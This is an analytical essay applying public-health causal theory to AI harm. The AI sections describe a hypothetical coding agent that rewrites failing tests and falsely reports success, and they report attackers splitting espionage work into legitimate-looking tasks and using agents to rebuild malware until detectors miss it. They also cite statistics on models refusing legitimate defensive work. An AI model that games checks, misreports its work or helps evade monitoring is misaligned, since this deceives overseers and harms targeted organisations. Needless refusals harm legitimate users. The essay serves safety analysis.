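The two measures differed in how much they blocked. Removing the carbon monoxide ended nearly all suicides by household gas, whereas the new OxyContin pill could not stop people from swallowing too many, and a few found ways around it. But a measure that blocks 40% of a common kind of misuse should still save many lives if the people it stops have no substitute. The more important difference between the two measures was in how many people switched to a substitute.

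A small survey gives an idea of its size. Cicero and Ellis asked 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Leaving aside those who carried on with OxyContin, about eleven people switched for every one who stopped, so d is about 0.9. The true figure is probably lower, because people who gave up drugs without treatment would not have been surveyed.

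Displacement below 100% can still cancel the whole benefit if the substitute is more dangerous. The formula treats each replacement as being as harmful as the act it replaces. If a replacement does s times as much harm, the last term becomes (1 − d × s). Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin. If it were twice as lethal, the new pill would prevent no deaths overall once half of the people it stopped had switched to heroin, and deaths would rise if more switched. Anyone estimating a safety measure's benefit needs to know what the people it stops do instead, and how many of them do it.

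Heroin was an easy substitute for OxyContin because it was cheap, it acted on the body in a similar way, and dealers already sold it. Evans and colleagues found evidence that availability mattered. They divided the states into four groups, based on whether each was above or below the median for heroin deaths and for oxycodone consumption before 2010. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states above the median on both, where many people were at risk of switching and the heroin trade was well established. No similar trade supplied a substitute for household gas as a means of suicide. People with an addiction also need the drug every day, whereas a suicidal crisis often passes.

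Suppliers can also cause displacement. When American authorities restricted some methamphetamine ingredients, the effect on the drug's price did not last, because producers switched to unregulated ones. Purdue Pharma was the only legal maker of OxyContin and withdrew the old pill everywhere at once, so no rival could supply it. Users still undid the benefit by switching to a different drug.

The British suicide figures show that determined people do not always find a substitute, so Cicero and Ellis's conclusion that people who want a drug will get it somehow does not hold for determined people in general. Alpert and colleagues recommend treating addiction to reduce the demand that heroin would otherwise meet, and they think restrictions might work better if they covered opioids and their substitutes together. They add that the new pill may do more good in the long run, because people already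 addicted in 2010 had a strong reason to look for a replacement, but someone who never starts misusing OxyContin may never look for heroin. Their data cover only the first three years, during which the increase in heroin deaths kept growing.

### A thousand dollars a month

Neither the gas suppliers nor Purdue Pharma did anything about the reasons for people's distress or addiction. Giving money to poor people is an attempt to address an earlier cause, since fundamental cause theory holds that money is one of the resources that protect people against many diseases at once. In November 2020 two non-profit organisations began paying 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years. Researchers had chosen them at random from 3,000 participants, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

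Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, report on the participants' health. The participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined. There was plenty of room for improvement, since at the start 29% had no health insurance and 27% had gone without medical care because of its cost.

In the first year, the people who received the larger payments were less stressed and had less trouble affording food, but both benefits had disappeared by the end of the programme. Recipients went to hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more often, and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. They did not exercise more, sleep better or get more cancer screenings or vaccinations, and neither their own reports nor blood tests showed any improvement in their physical health. Miller and colleagues also found no effect on the health of recipients' children.

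For most outcomes, the trial is unlikely to have missed a benefit because it had too few participants. The researchers can rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 standard deviations in their overall index of physical health, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between participants. They would have detected an improvement as large as the usual health gap between richer and poorer Americans would suggest. However, the trial cannot show whether the money saved lives, because so few people of this age die that the results are compatible with anything up to a 79% reduction in mortality.

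Other American trials found similarly little. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, families who received $400 a month during the pandemic ate better and made fewer hospital visits, but did not report better health. Mothers of newborns who received $333 a month did not rate their children's health any higher than other mothers did. Some studies of larger groups are more encouraging, including research that linked increases in a tax credit for working families to healthier infants. Those studies relied on policy changes, which makes it harder to be sure the money was responsible.

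Miller and colleagues conclude that organisations trying to reduce health inequality may do better with more direct measures, such as expanding health insurance or lowering prescription drug prices. They add that cash may still be worth giving because it lets people buy what they value most.

### The argument for working on immediate causes

The epidemiologists Rothman, Adami and Trichopoulos had reached a similar practical conclusion in 1998, in an article in *The Lancet* that asked whether the mission of epidemiology should include eradicating poverty. According to Greer, Bekker and colleagues (2018), in *Political analysis in public health*, the article's answer was a firm no, because society is hard to change and epidemiologists have no special power to change it. Rothman and colleagues gave the example of abolishing nuclear weapons, which public health experts can recommend but cannot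 bring about. But people can act at once on knowledge of a proximal cause. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer has a reason to quit and can do so without waiting for a fairer society.

Trichopoulos defended this position again a few years later, in *Are epidemiologists becoming victims of the success of their discipline?* (Trichopoulos and Lagiou, 2001). He and Lagiou wrote that health professionals should certainly speak up for the elimination of social inequality, but that eradicating poverty is a task for economists, sociologists and above all political leaders. They also complained that no field had been particularly successful in identifying which social factors cause disease and how. Their argument is partly about which professions should do what, and it need not bind a government, which employs economists as well as epidemiologists. The complaint about missing mechanisms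 is harder to dismiss. People who tried to improve health by raising incomes in Illinois and Texas had a plausible account of how the payments would do this, but the payments did not improve health.

The British gas supply is a good example of how much a measure against an immediate cause can achieve, but it does not support Rothman and colleagues' emphasis on informing individuals. Like an air bag, the safer gas protected people without their having to know or do anything. Greer and colleagues say experts now widely accept that information alone rarely changes behaviour. They also list bans on smoking in public places, higher taxes on alcohol and road safety measures among the successes of public health advocacy. Those measures required political action, but they did not require ending poverty.

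Michael Marmot, who has studied health inequalities for more than forty years, gives the opposing view in *Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* (2017). He agrees that smoking causes illness and that cleaning up a water supply helps everyone. But like Link and Phelan, he wants epidemiologists to study the "causes of the causes".

On this view, a few years of cash are a poor test because they do not remove a lifelong disadvantage. Marmot traces the damage to early childhood. Children in poorer families do worse on tests of early development, which predict how they will do at school, and people with less education have worse health as adults. For a participant who joined the American trial at 35, three years of payments could not change their childhood or give them a degree.

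Having more money also doesn't always mean being able to do more with it. Marmot compares a poor part of Baltimore, where the median household income was $17,000 and men lived to 62, with Costa Rica, where national income per person was $14,000 and men lived to 77. The comparison overstates Baltimore's relative income, because a household's income may have to support several people. The 15-year gap is still very large, and it suggests that schools, crime and the chance of steady work matter in ways that a monthly payment cannot quickly change.

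A study of Swedish lottery players weakens the reply that three years are too short for the effects of money to appear, because it found that larger prizes made no difference to mortality up to ten years later. But lottery winners are also adults, so their results do not settle what would happen if a government kept children out of poverty from the start. Marmot admits that he has no randomised trial of this, because the results would take more than sixty years to arrive.

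The uncertainty matters because the possible benefit is large. Marmot and colleagues calculated that 202,000 fewer people aged 30 and over would die in England each year if everyone had the death rate of people with a university education. This overstates what any policy could achieve, since ill health can keep people from getting an education. But a policy that prevented only 1% of those deaths would save about as many lives each year as the fall in suicides after the gas supply changed, although the gas suppliers had the advantage of knowing exactly what to remove.

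## Which causes of AI harm are proximal and which are fundamental

Applying fundamental cause theory to AI requires deciding which causes of harm are fundamental, like poverty, and which are proximal, like cigarettes. The model could reasonably be classed as either.

### Two ways to draw the analogy

Suppose a developer trains a model that tends to hide its mistakes, and a bank, a hospital and an airline all build products on it. The bank adds a program that rechecks every figure, the hospital has doctors read each summary, and the airline does nothing. Each control protects only the customer that uses it. The customers are like the families in Link and Phelan's example of contaminated meat, who must each protect themselves. On this view, the model is the deeper cause of the harm, and retraining it protects every customer at once.

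Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare AI with air pollution in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*. Exposure to pollution depends on where people live, whereas a single model update can change what millions of people encounter wherever they are. Safety engineers worry about a similar problem in machinery, which McDermid and colleagues describe as common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several parts of a system at nearly the same time. A flaw in a model's weights could likewise disable thousands of products at once.

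If one model refuses to help a thief break into a company's website, the thief may try another model, buy a ready-made tool or hire someone. In this case, the model's answer is the proximal cause of harm, and the more fundamental causes are the thief's motive and money, the owner's failure to fix security flaws, and the commercial competition that pushes developers to release products early.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one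 would make the car look worse than its competitors, though more accurate vision might have given them less reason to do so. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

### Which candidates qualify

Phelan and colleagues list four features of a fundamental cause. The table applies them as tests to AI, with kinds of harm in place of diseases. The answers are judgements, since no one has tested the theory on AI harms the way epidemiologists have tested it on death records.

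| Candidate | Many kinds of harm? | Many routes? | Flexible resource? | Persists when a route closes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer from a model | No | No | No | No |
| An attacker's motive | Sometimes | Yes | No | Only if the attacker can switch |
| An attacker's money, skill and contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A target's lack of money and expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes, one the target lacks | Yes |
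| Commercial competition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model's trained disposition | If it carries over between settings | Yes, in an agent with several tools | Yes, combined with the model's abilities | Until someone retrains the model |

An attacker's money, skill and contacts are useful for fraud, theft and sabotage, and can help replace a lost tool. In the original theory, the resources belong to the people at risk, so the wealth and expertise of potential victims fit it even more closely. A large bank can pay for protection against each new kind of attack, while a small clinic may struggle to defend against even the old ones. A particular weakness, such as a program that needs repair, is only a mechanism, because the clinic could repair it and still be the easiest target next year.

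AI may also give people with more resources a new advantage. Parikh and colleagues hypothesize that income could affect health partly by determining who can afford the best AI tools, and so who gets the best health information, though they note that this still needs direct evidence. In the American survey they use, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

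Motives are harder to classify. Many OxyContin users switched to heroin, but most people who could no longer use gas for suicide after Britain's supply became safer did not switch to another method. So even a strong motive does not always keep causing harm once one means of acting on it is removed.

Competition has three of the four features of a fundamental cause, but it is not a resource. If a regulator bans one way of cutting corners, companies still have a reason to look for another. Phelan and colleagues trace their theory to the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, who called a cause "basic" if its effect endures because a new mechanism emerges as an old one declines. That definition does not require a resource, so competition can be a basic cause of AI harm without being a fundamental one in the stricter sense.

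In cases of misuse, a capable model can itself become one of an attacker's flexible resources, because it supplies knowledge and skill that are useful in many situations. If only one such model existed, making it refuse would deprive attackers of a resource they could not easily replace. But models of a given ability become cheaper and more numerous. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3.

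These figures suggest that AI meets Link and Phelan's condition that the field must keep changing. They also explain why a refusal by one model usually leaves attackers other routes. The fundamental causes of harm from misuse are the resources of attackers and their targets, and a particular model's compliance is a proximal cause. The exception is an ability that only one or two developers' models have, until others gain it.

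Misaligned behaviour can occur without an attacker. *AI Safety* (2026) describes model-level alignment failures as patterns in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, and separates them from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which the model acts. For example, training might leave a programming agent with a strong tendency to finish tasks by any means. If the operator stops it from deleting a failing test, it may rewrite the test. If the operator prevents that too, it may falsely report success. The tendency remains after each restriction, and the agent's general abilities give it new ways to act on it.

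Link and Phelan's theory allows for a cause of this kind. They suggest that the immune system could be fundamental, and so could a psychological trait such as a mastery orientation, which is roughly a person's belief that they can control what happens to them.

A trained disposition is therefore the best candidate for a fundamental cause of misaligned behaviour, provided it carries over from one setting to another. Incidents during tests of AI agents offer some evidence on whether it does. If it does not carry over, the model has separate bad habits that the developer can deal with one at a time.

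Singhal would object to locating the cause in the model, because Singhal treats rogueness as the distance between a model's behaviour and a line that people drew, not as a property of the model. The same persistence may be welcome in an agent that is looking for an obscure bug, but a developer who wants the agent to stay behind the line in every deployment still has to change the tendency that makes it cross. Competition may then explain why the developer released the agent without making that change.

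### Early in the supply chain

A cause of AI harm is fundamental if it can still lead to harm after one attempt fails. The model comes early in the supply chain, but that doesn't make it the fundamental cause of every harm. Suppose the training data give the wrong dose for a common medicine. The mistake reaches every product built on the model, but one correction removes it and nothing takes its place. A thief's savings, by contrast, may become relevant only on the day before a break-in, but if it fails, the thief can use them to try again in a different way.

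An early cause also does not necessarily lead to harm. Some developers treat a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself as a critical threshold. McDermid and colleagues argue that this ability could contribute to many different harms, but that the copies might also draw cats or look for early signs of cancer.

Public health has had similar trouble with the word "upstream". *Framing action to reduce health inequalities* reports Lundberg's objection that the story behind the metaphor was originally about intervening early, before people fall into the river. People later used the metaphor to distinguish large social causes from small individual ones instead.

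### Where measures act

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its effects into five steps. Their main example is a spear phishing attack on an arms manufacturer, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to particular people to trick them into giving access.

| Step | What happens | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a capable model | Leaving out a dangerous ability, training the model to refuse |
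| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Releasing it in stages, closing abusive accounts |
| Use | The criminal uses it to write messages to staff | Keeping staff contact details private, threatening punishment |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's files | Training staff, limiting who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state learns how to exploit a weapon's weaknesses | Planting misleading documents among the real ones |

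Measures built into the weights all act at the first step, and deployment-level measures are spread across the other four. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps capability-modifying. They call measures at the last three adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI abilities that people already have. They count safety classifiers as capability-modifying because a classifier changes what users can get from the system, even though it is not in the weights.

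Bernardi and colleagues want more effort to go into adaptation, partly because limiting what a model knows about virology, for example, also makes it less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease. But adaptation can be slow. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its consequences.

The same steps can describe a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends any harm. Here the "use" is that companies, governments and armies increasingly rely on AI to make decisions. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions that no person can effectively oversee, and the impact could range from bad decisions to catastrophe.

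The chain helps identify places to intervene, but it begins when someone develops an AI system, so it leaves out earlier causes, such as the criminal's money and the developer's competitors. Someone who relied on the chain alone could put a measure at every step and still overlook the causes that keep leading to new attempts.

### Krieger's objection

The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argues in *Proximal, distal, and the politics of causation* (2008) that the words "proximal" and "distal" do more harm than good because they confuse distance in space, distance in time, the level at which a cause operates and how strong it is. She would rather discuss levels, pathways and power.

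Anatomists first used "proximal" and "distal" for parts of the body nearer to or farther from its centre. Krieger argues that physics then encouraged people to assume that nearer causes are stronger, since forces such as gravity weaken with distance. That assumption does not always hold for social causes, because a decision in Washington can determine who gets health care on the other side of the country.

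Krieger also thinks the terms separate things that happen together. Frakt's *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm* quotes her description of a cigarette as both a burning mass of leaves that carries carcinogens into the lungs and a profitable product that involves advertisers, tax collectors and trade agreements. Neither comes before the other, and any policy on smoking creates winners and losers. Frakt adds that causes can work in both directions. For example, people's income affects where they live, which in turn affects their income.

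A chatbot is both a set of weights that produces text and a product that a company has to sell, so training it to refuse more often changes both its outputs and its sales. The boundary between model and context can also move. *AI Safety* treats a model and its guardrails as one system, which can become a component of a larger system that needs its own safety measures.

Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, accept many of Krieger's criticisms but want to keep the words "proximal" and "distal". They consider "levels" even less precise, and they think the two words are clear enough if they refer only to positions on a causal pathway. One cause is distal to another if it acts through that other cause, regardless of which came first. They define a cause as something that would change the outcome if someone changed it. In their examples, a social cause of disease can be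 distal, parallel or proximal. The deployment context of an AI model can also be any of these.

Cholera is more common among poor people because they have less access to clean water. Exposure to the bacteria is the proximal cause, and poverty is the distal cause because it acts through that exposure. Similarly, pressure to release a model early may leave less time for alignment training, and the resulting model may give more harmful help. Rothman and colleagues claimed that interventions become less effective the further they are from the disease. Ross and Kendler disagree, citing alcohol, where restrictions on marketing and availability work better than treating individual drinkers.

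In their second example, a person's genes and the amount of processed meat they eat both affect the risk of stomach cancer. Neither works through the other, so the causes are parallel. A model's advice and a website's weak login are often parallel causes of a theft. Suppose a thief without AI succeeds in 2% of attempts against well-defended sites and 10% against neglected ones, and the model's advice triples both rates. The advice then adds 4 percentage points at the well-defended sites and 20 at the neglected ones. Repairing a site therefore reduces the damage the model can do there, and a refusal by the model matters most where defences are weak.

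Social causes can also be the proximal ones. Some parents have genes that make them more likely to take their children to museums or have challenging conversations at dinner, which helps the children at school even if they did not inherit those genes. The home is the proximal cause, and the parents' genes act through it. An AI system can also change its surroundings. If it seems more efficient than the staff, managers may give it more decisions, until its work becomes too complicated for people to check. Any harm the model then causes through this lack of oversight has a social proximal cause. Requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions could block this pathway without changing the model's weights, provided that the person still understands what they are approving.

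### A worked example

Harm averted, H × c × b × (1 − d), can depend heavily on the causes behind an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that people would commit 1,000 harmful acts a year (H), that 60% of them would pass through one company's model (c = 0.6), and that its safeguards block 90% of those (b = 0.9). If 80% of the blocked acts happen anyway by other means (d = 0.8), the safeguards avert 108 acts a year.

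| Change | Calculation | Acts averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 108 |
| Safeguards block 99% | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.99 × 0.2 | About 119 |
| Displacement falls to 40% | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 324 |

Raising the blocking rate from 90% to 99% would be a great technical achievement, letting through only a tenth as many harmful requests, but it would avert only about 11 more acts because most of the people it stops go elsewhere. Halving this displacement would triple the benefit. Other developers could achieve this by adopting similar safeguards, and website owners could do so by fixing the weaknesses that every attacker relies on.

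The example does not show that reducing displacement is the better use of effort. One company may be able to improve its own safeguards in a month, while persuading all its competitors to do the same could take years or prove impossible. Safeguards can also reduce harm by forcing attackers to use less effective alternatives, such as a weaker model, even if very few attackers give up. If acts carried out by other means did half as much damage on average, the original safeguards would prevent as much harm as averting 324 full-scale acts, even with displacement still at 80%.

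With misaligned behaviour, displacement can happen within a single task. If the operator stops the programming agent from deleting a test, the agent may rewrite the test instead, replacing one harmful act with another. Retraining the agent not to look for such replacements would reduce d, but model-level measures can seldom reduce it when a human attacker is looking for the alternatives.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

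Unlike bacteria evolving resistance to a drug, attackers can read about a new safeguard and plan a response the same day. Finding and sharing alternatives can still take time, so an estimate of displacement from a measure's first month may be too low. Attackers' ability to plan also helps defenders, because people who can foresee a punishment may decide against the crime. Bernardi and colleagues therefore place penalties before the "use" step, although courts impose them only after the harm.

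A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that it hosts, which nobody can do with a social class. A disposition could therefore meet all four tests for a fundamental cause this week and disappear with next week's update. Parikh and colleagues see such changes as a problem for research, because the model may be different by the time researchers measure its effects. The changes are also an opportunity to improve safety, though not with open-weight models.

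The worst AI risks are also unlike the harms that fundamental cause theory explains. The theory is about differences between groups, and researchers can test it because millions of people die of ordinary causes. A catastrophe may happen once or never. If 999 of the 1,000 acts in the example were small frauds and the other would kill a million people, a measure that averted 324 of the 1,000 acts at random would leave a 68% chance that the deadly one went ahead. A measure that stopped only the deadly act would be far more valuable, although it would barely change the total number of acts. The people able to carry out that act would probably have more money and skill than the average fraudster, so the displacement rate for fraud would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

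## Phishing emails and other requests that look harmless

To refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, a model needs information that distinguishes them. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for many kinds of misuse, the model doesn't receive that information. If they are right, even perfect alignment training could not block many of these harmful acts without also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

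### The argument from phishing

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message might remind an employee of an urgent project deadline and ask them to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from the linked page, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

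Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Many harmful acts require only outputs that other people want for legitimate purposes.
2. What makes such an act harmful is a fact outside the request, such as what the linked page does.
3. The person making the request decides what the model receives, and can leave that fact out.
4. The model must therefore either help both kinds of user or refuse both.
5. Refusing both usually costs too much. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to stop writing emails.

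This is why they would put most defences against misuse outside the model, where the missing fact may be available. An email filter, for example, can check the link.

This differs from the more common complaint that jailbreaks defeat alignment training. Even if developers fixed every jailbreak, the criminal would still get the email, because writing it breaks no rule.

Disinformation poses a similar problem. Even if a developer managed to train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

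Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their rule where the model needs no further facts, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They now say this example fits their rule, but still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

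That correction shows that the case for refusing everyone depends heavily on how much it would hurt legitimate users, which varies with the type of content. Where few people would miss the legitimate use, it can be sensible to train the model to refuse all such requests, even though it cannot tell who is asking. This brings their position closer to that of O'Keefe, who would decide case by case.

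Their argument is about misuse, which includes students having a chatbot do their homework. They think it applies less well to accidents, bias and prompt injection.

They first recommend defending the places where attackers use a model's outputs, such as inboxes and social media. They also recommend judging a model by how much risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. By that standard, they and other researchers had found that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The finding about vulnerabilities is probably out of date, because language models can now find thousands of severe ones, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) note in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

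Narayanan and Kapoor would also change red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think any model can be misused, so testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to defend against it. They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look. A developer that discovered its model was useful to hackers, and had no way to prevent this, would have to admit it when releasing the model.

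### One malicious request in ten thousand

The harm done by refusing everyone also depends on how rare malicious users are. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot for the same email about an urgent deadline, and 100 of them are criminals. Refusing them all stops the 100 criminals but unfairly refuses 999,900 other people. Reading the requests more carefully cannot identify the criminals, because every request has the same text.

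Suppose the company finds a warning sign that appears in 90% of the criminals' accounts and 1% of the others. If it flags every account with the sign, it flags 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are criminals. If it has a second sign that is just as accurate and independent of the first, it can flag only accounts that show both. That leaves 81 criminals and about 100 innocent people, so about 45% of the flagged users are criminals.

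| Rule | Criminals stopped | Others stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flag accounts with one sign | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flag accounts with two signs | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |
| Flag accounts with three signs | About 73 | About 1 | About 99% |

The same calculation can be written in terms of odds:

odds after a sign = odds before × (share of criminals who show it ÷ share of others who show it)

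The odds that a user is a criminal start at 1 to 9,999. Each sign multiplies them by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01), so one sign raises them to about 1 to 111 and two raise them to about 1 to 1.2. The text doesn't change the odds, because criminals and honest users send it equally often in this example.

The improvement depends heavily on the signs being independent. Some businesses hire consultants to send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and those consultants might show every sign that a criminal does. If half of the innocent people with one sign also had the other, the company would flag about 5,000 of them along with the 81 criminals, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. Even if 45% of flags were right, a flag would be a better reason to have someone review the account than to close it.

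Accounts can provide signs of a user's intent because they contain many requests. An account's history can show, for example, that a customer has requested the same email in the names of forty different companies, which a single email would not reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account may have made hundreds of queries, and that investigators can use an attack that has already happened as evidence of what the user intended. They might match posts from a disinformation campaign to text that one account generated. A payment record or a verified employer can also help.

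*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a system that keeps each user's most suspicious messages, up to 30, and has a language model judge them together. In the paper's tests, a simpler check of the most recent messages worked well when most of them were harmful. The system that kept the most suspicious messages was still somewhat accurate when a user hid harmful messages among many harmless ones.

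Criminals can respond by spreading an attack across several accounts. When Brown and colleagues simulated such attacks, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of them, compared with nearly all the attacks confined to one conversation. Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough weak warning signs accumulate. It detected the attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for around 99% of traffic.

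These simulations had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with 9,999 in the example above. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. So a large AI company would probably gain less from the monitor than the tests suggest, unless it first narrowed the traffic to a riskier group.

### When the model has more information

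Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in early 2024, when a typical request to a chatbot was a few lines of text. An agent in 2026 can read a folder of files, build the page that an email links to and send the email. A criminal who delegates the whole job gives the model evidence of the fraud, so the model can refuse without turning away honest users.

But the criminal still decides how much to delegate, and can ask one model for the email and build the page elsewhere. More context therefore helps most against people who are careless or who cannot do the incriminating part without AI, though it may also slow down the others.

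A spying campaign in 2025 tested both the model and the monitoring around it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group posed as security firms testing defences and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

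Claude could not check whether the targets had agreed to a security test, but it had far more information than a model that writes one email, because it worked inside the targets' systems, sometimes over several days. A test could explain much of the early activity. But Claude also sorted a company's confidential data by its intelligence value, which a test does not explain well. Claude's inability to check for consent therefore explains why it began to help better than why it continued. A model better at noticing when the work no longer fits its stated purpose might have stopped before the data was taken.

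Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several a second, a rate no human consultant could match. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations.

Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign, so the delay before detection is unclear. The delay was long enough for the group to steal data, and there are signs that it passed its access to other teams. Closing an account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. Monitoring probably protected organisations the group had not yet breached, but it came too late for the others.

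It is also unclear how much of the group's activity moved elsewhere, because Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models. *The safety penalty*, from Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, asserts that state-sponsored attackers banned from leading models switched to models they run themselves, but it gives no figures. If most of them did, much of the activity continued elsewhere, though the alternative models may have been less capable.

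Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier. Its researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the spying group with other attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk users. Phishing aimed at particular people was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users. The group was unusual because it linked its techniques so that the agent could carry out most of an attack by itself.

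A long account history is therefore useful only if investigators know what to look for. Counting suspicious techniques would not have identified the most dangerous user. But every account in the study had already been banned, so the comparison shows how hard it is to rank attackers by how dangerous they are. Telling attackers from honest customers may be easier.

The study also suggests that phishing is an unusually favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor. Users of 560 of the 832 accounts had Claude help develop malware (software designed to cause harm). Security professionals sometimes have reasons to build malware, but a model can usually infer more about a user's purpose from a request for it than from a request for an email about a deadline.

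A customer's identity can also mislead the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking who owned the key would have identified a legitimate customer, so to notice the theft, the company would have needed to see a change in how the key was used.

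### Defences at the target

An email filter checks every message sent to the inboxes it protects, whichever model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses the best defences against phishing. They say these tools have become fairly good over a couple of decades but do not give detection rates.

Attackers now use AI against such defences. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents researched and registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Each new detection rule used to slow attackers down. Anthropic warns that capable groups may now, at least in theory, get around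 rules faster than defenders can write them.

The group's main phishing method also abused the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the linked page is what makes a phishing email malicious, but a filter checking the page in this case could have found an ordinary one. Some of the facts that the model lacks may therefore be unavailable to the target's defenses too.

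This is evidence that filters can fail against a well-resourced group, but not that they usually fail. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical of misuse. An ordinary fraudster may send thousands of similar messages that existing filters recognise.

Targets can monitor their systems for intruders as well as try to keep them out. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to separate important security alerts from routine ones. By then the intruder had obtained credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Like Anthropic's account monitoring, Hugging Face's monitoring detected a real attack after some of the harm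 had occurred.

### When safeguards refuse the defenders

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

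Cisco Talos argues that such refusals give attackers an advantage, since attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. Talos says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face does not say by how much. Few organisations could have switched so easily. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and advises others to prepare a model of their own before an incident.

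*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. It used 2,390 requests from an American college competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, if evasive and unhelpfully vague answers are counted as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

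The models refused most often on the tasks where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement and kept the task the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement caused many of the refusals. The models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks.

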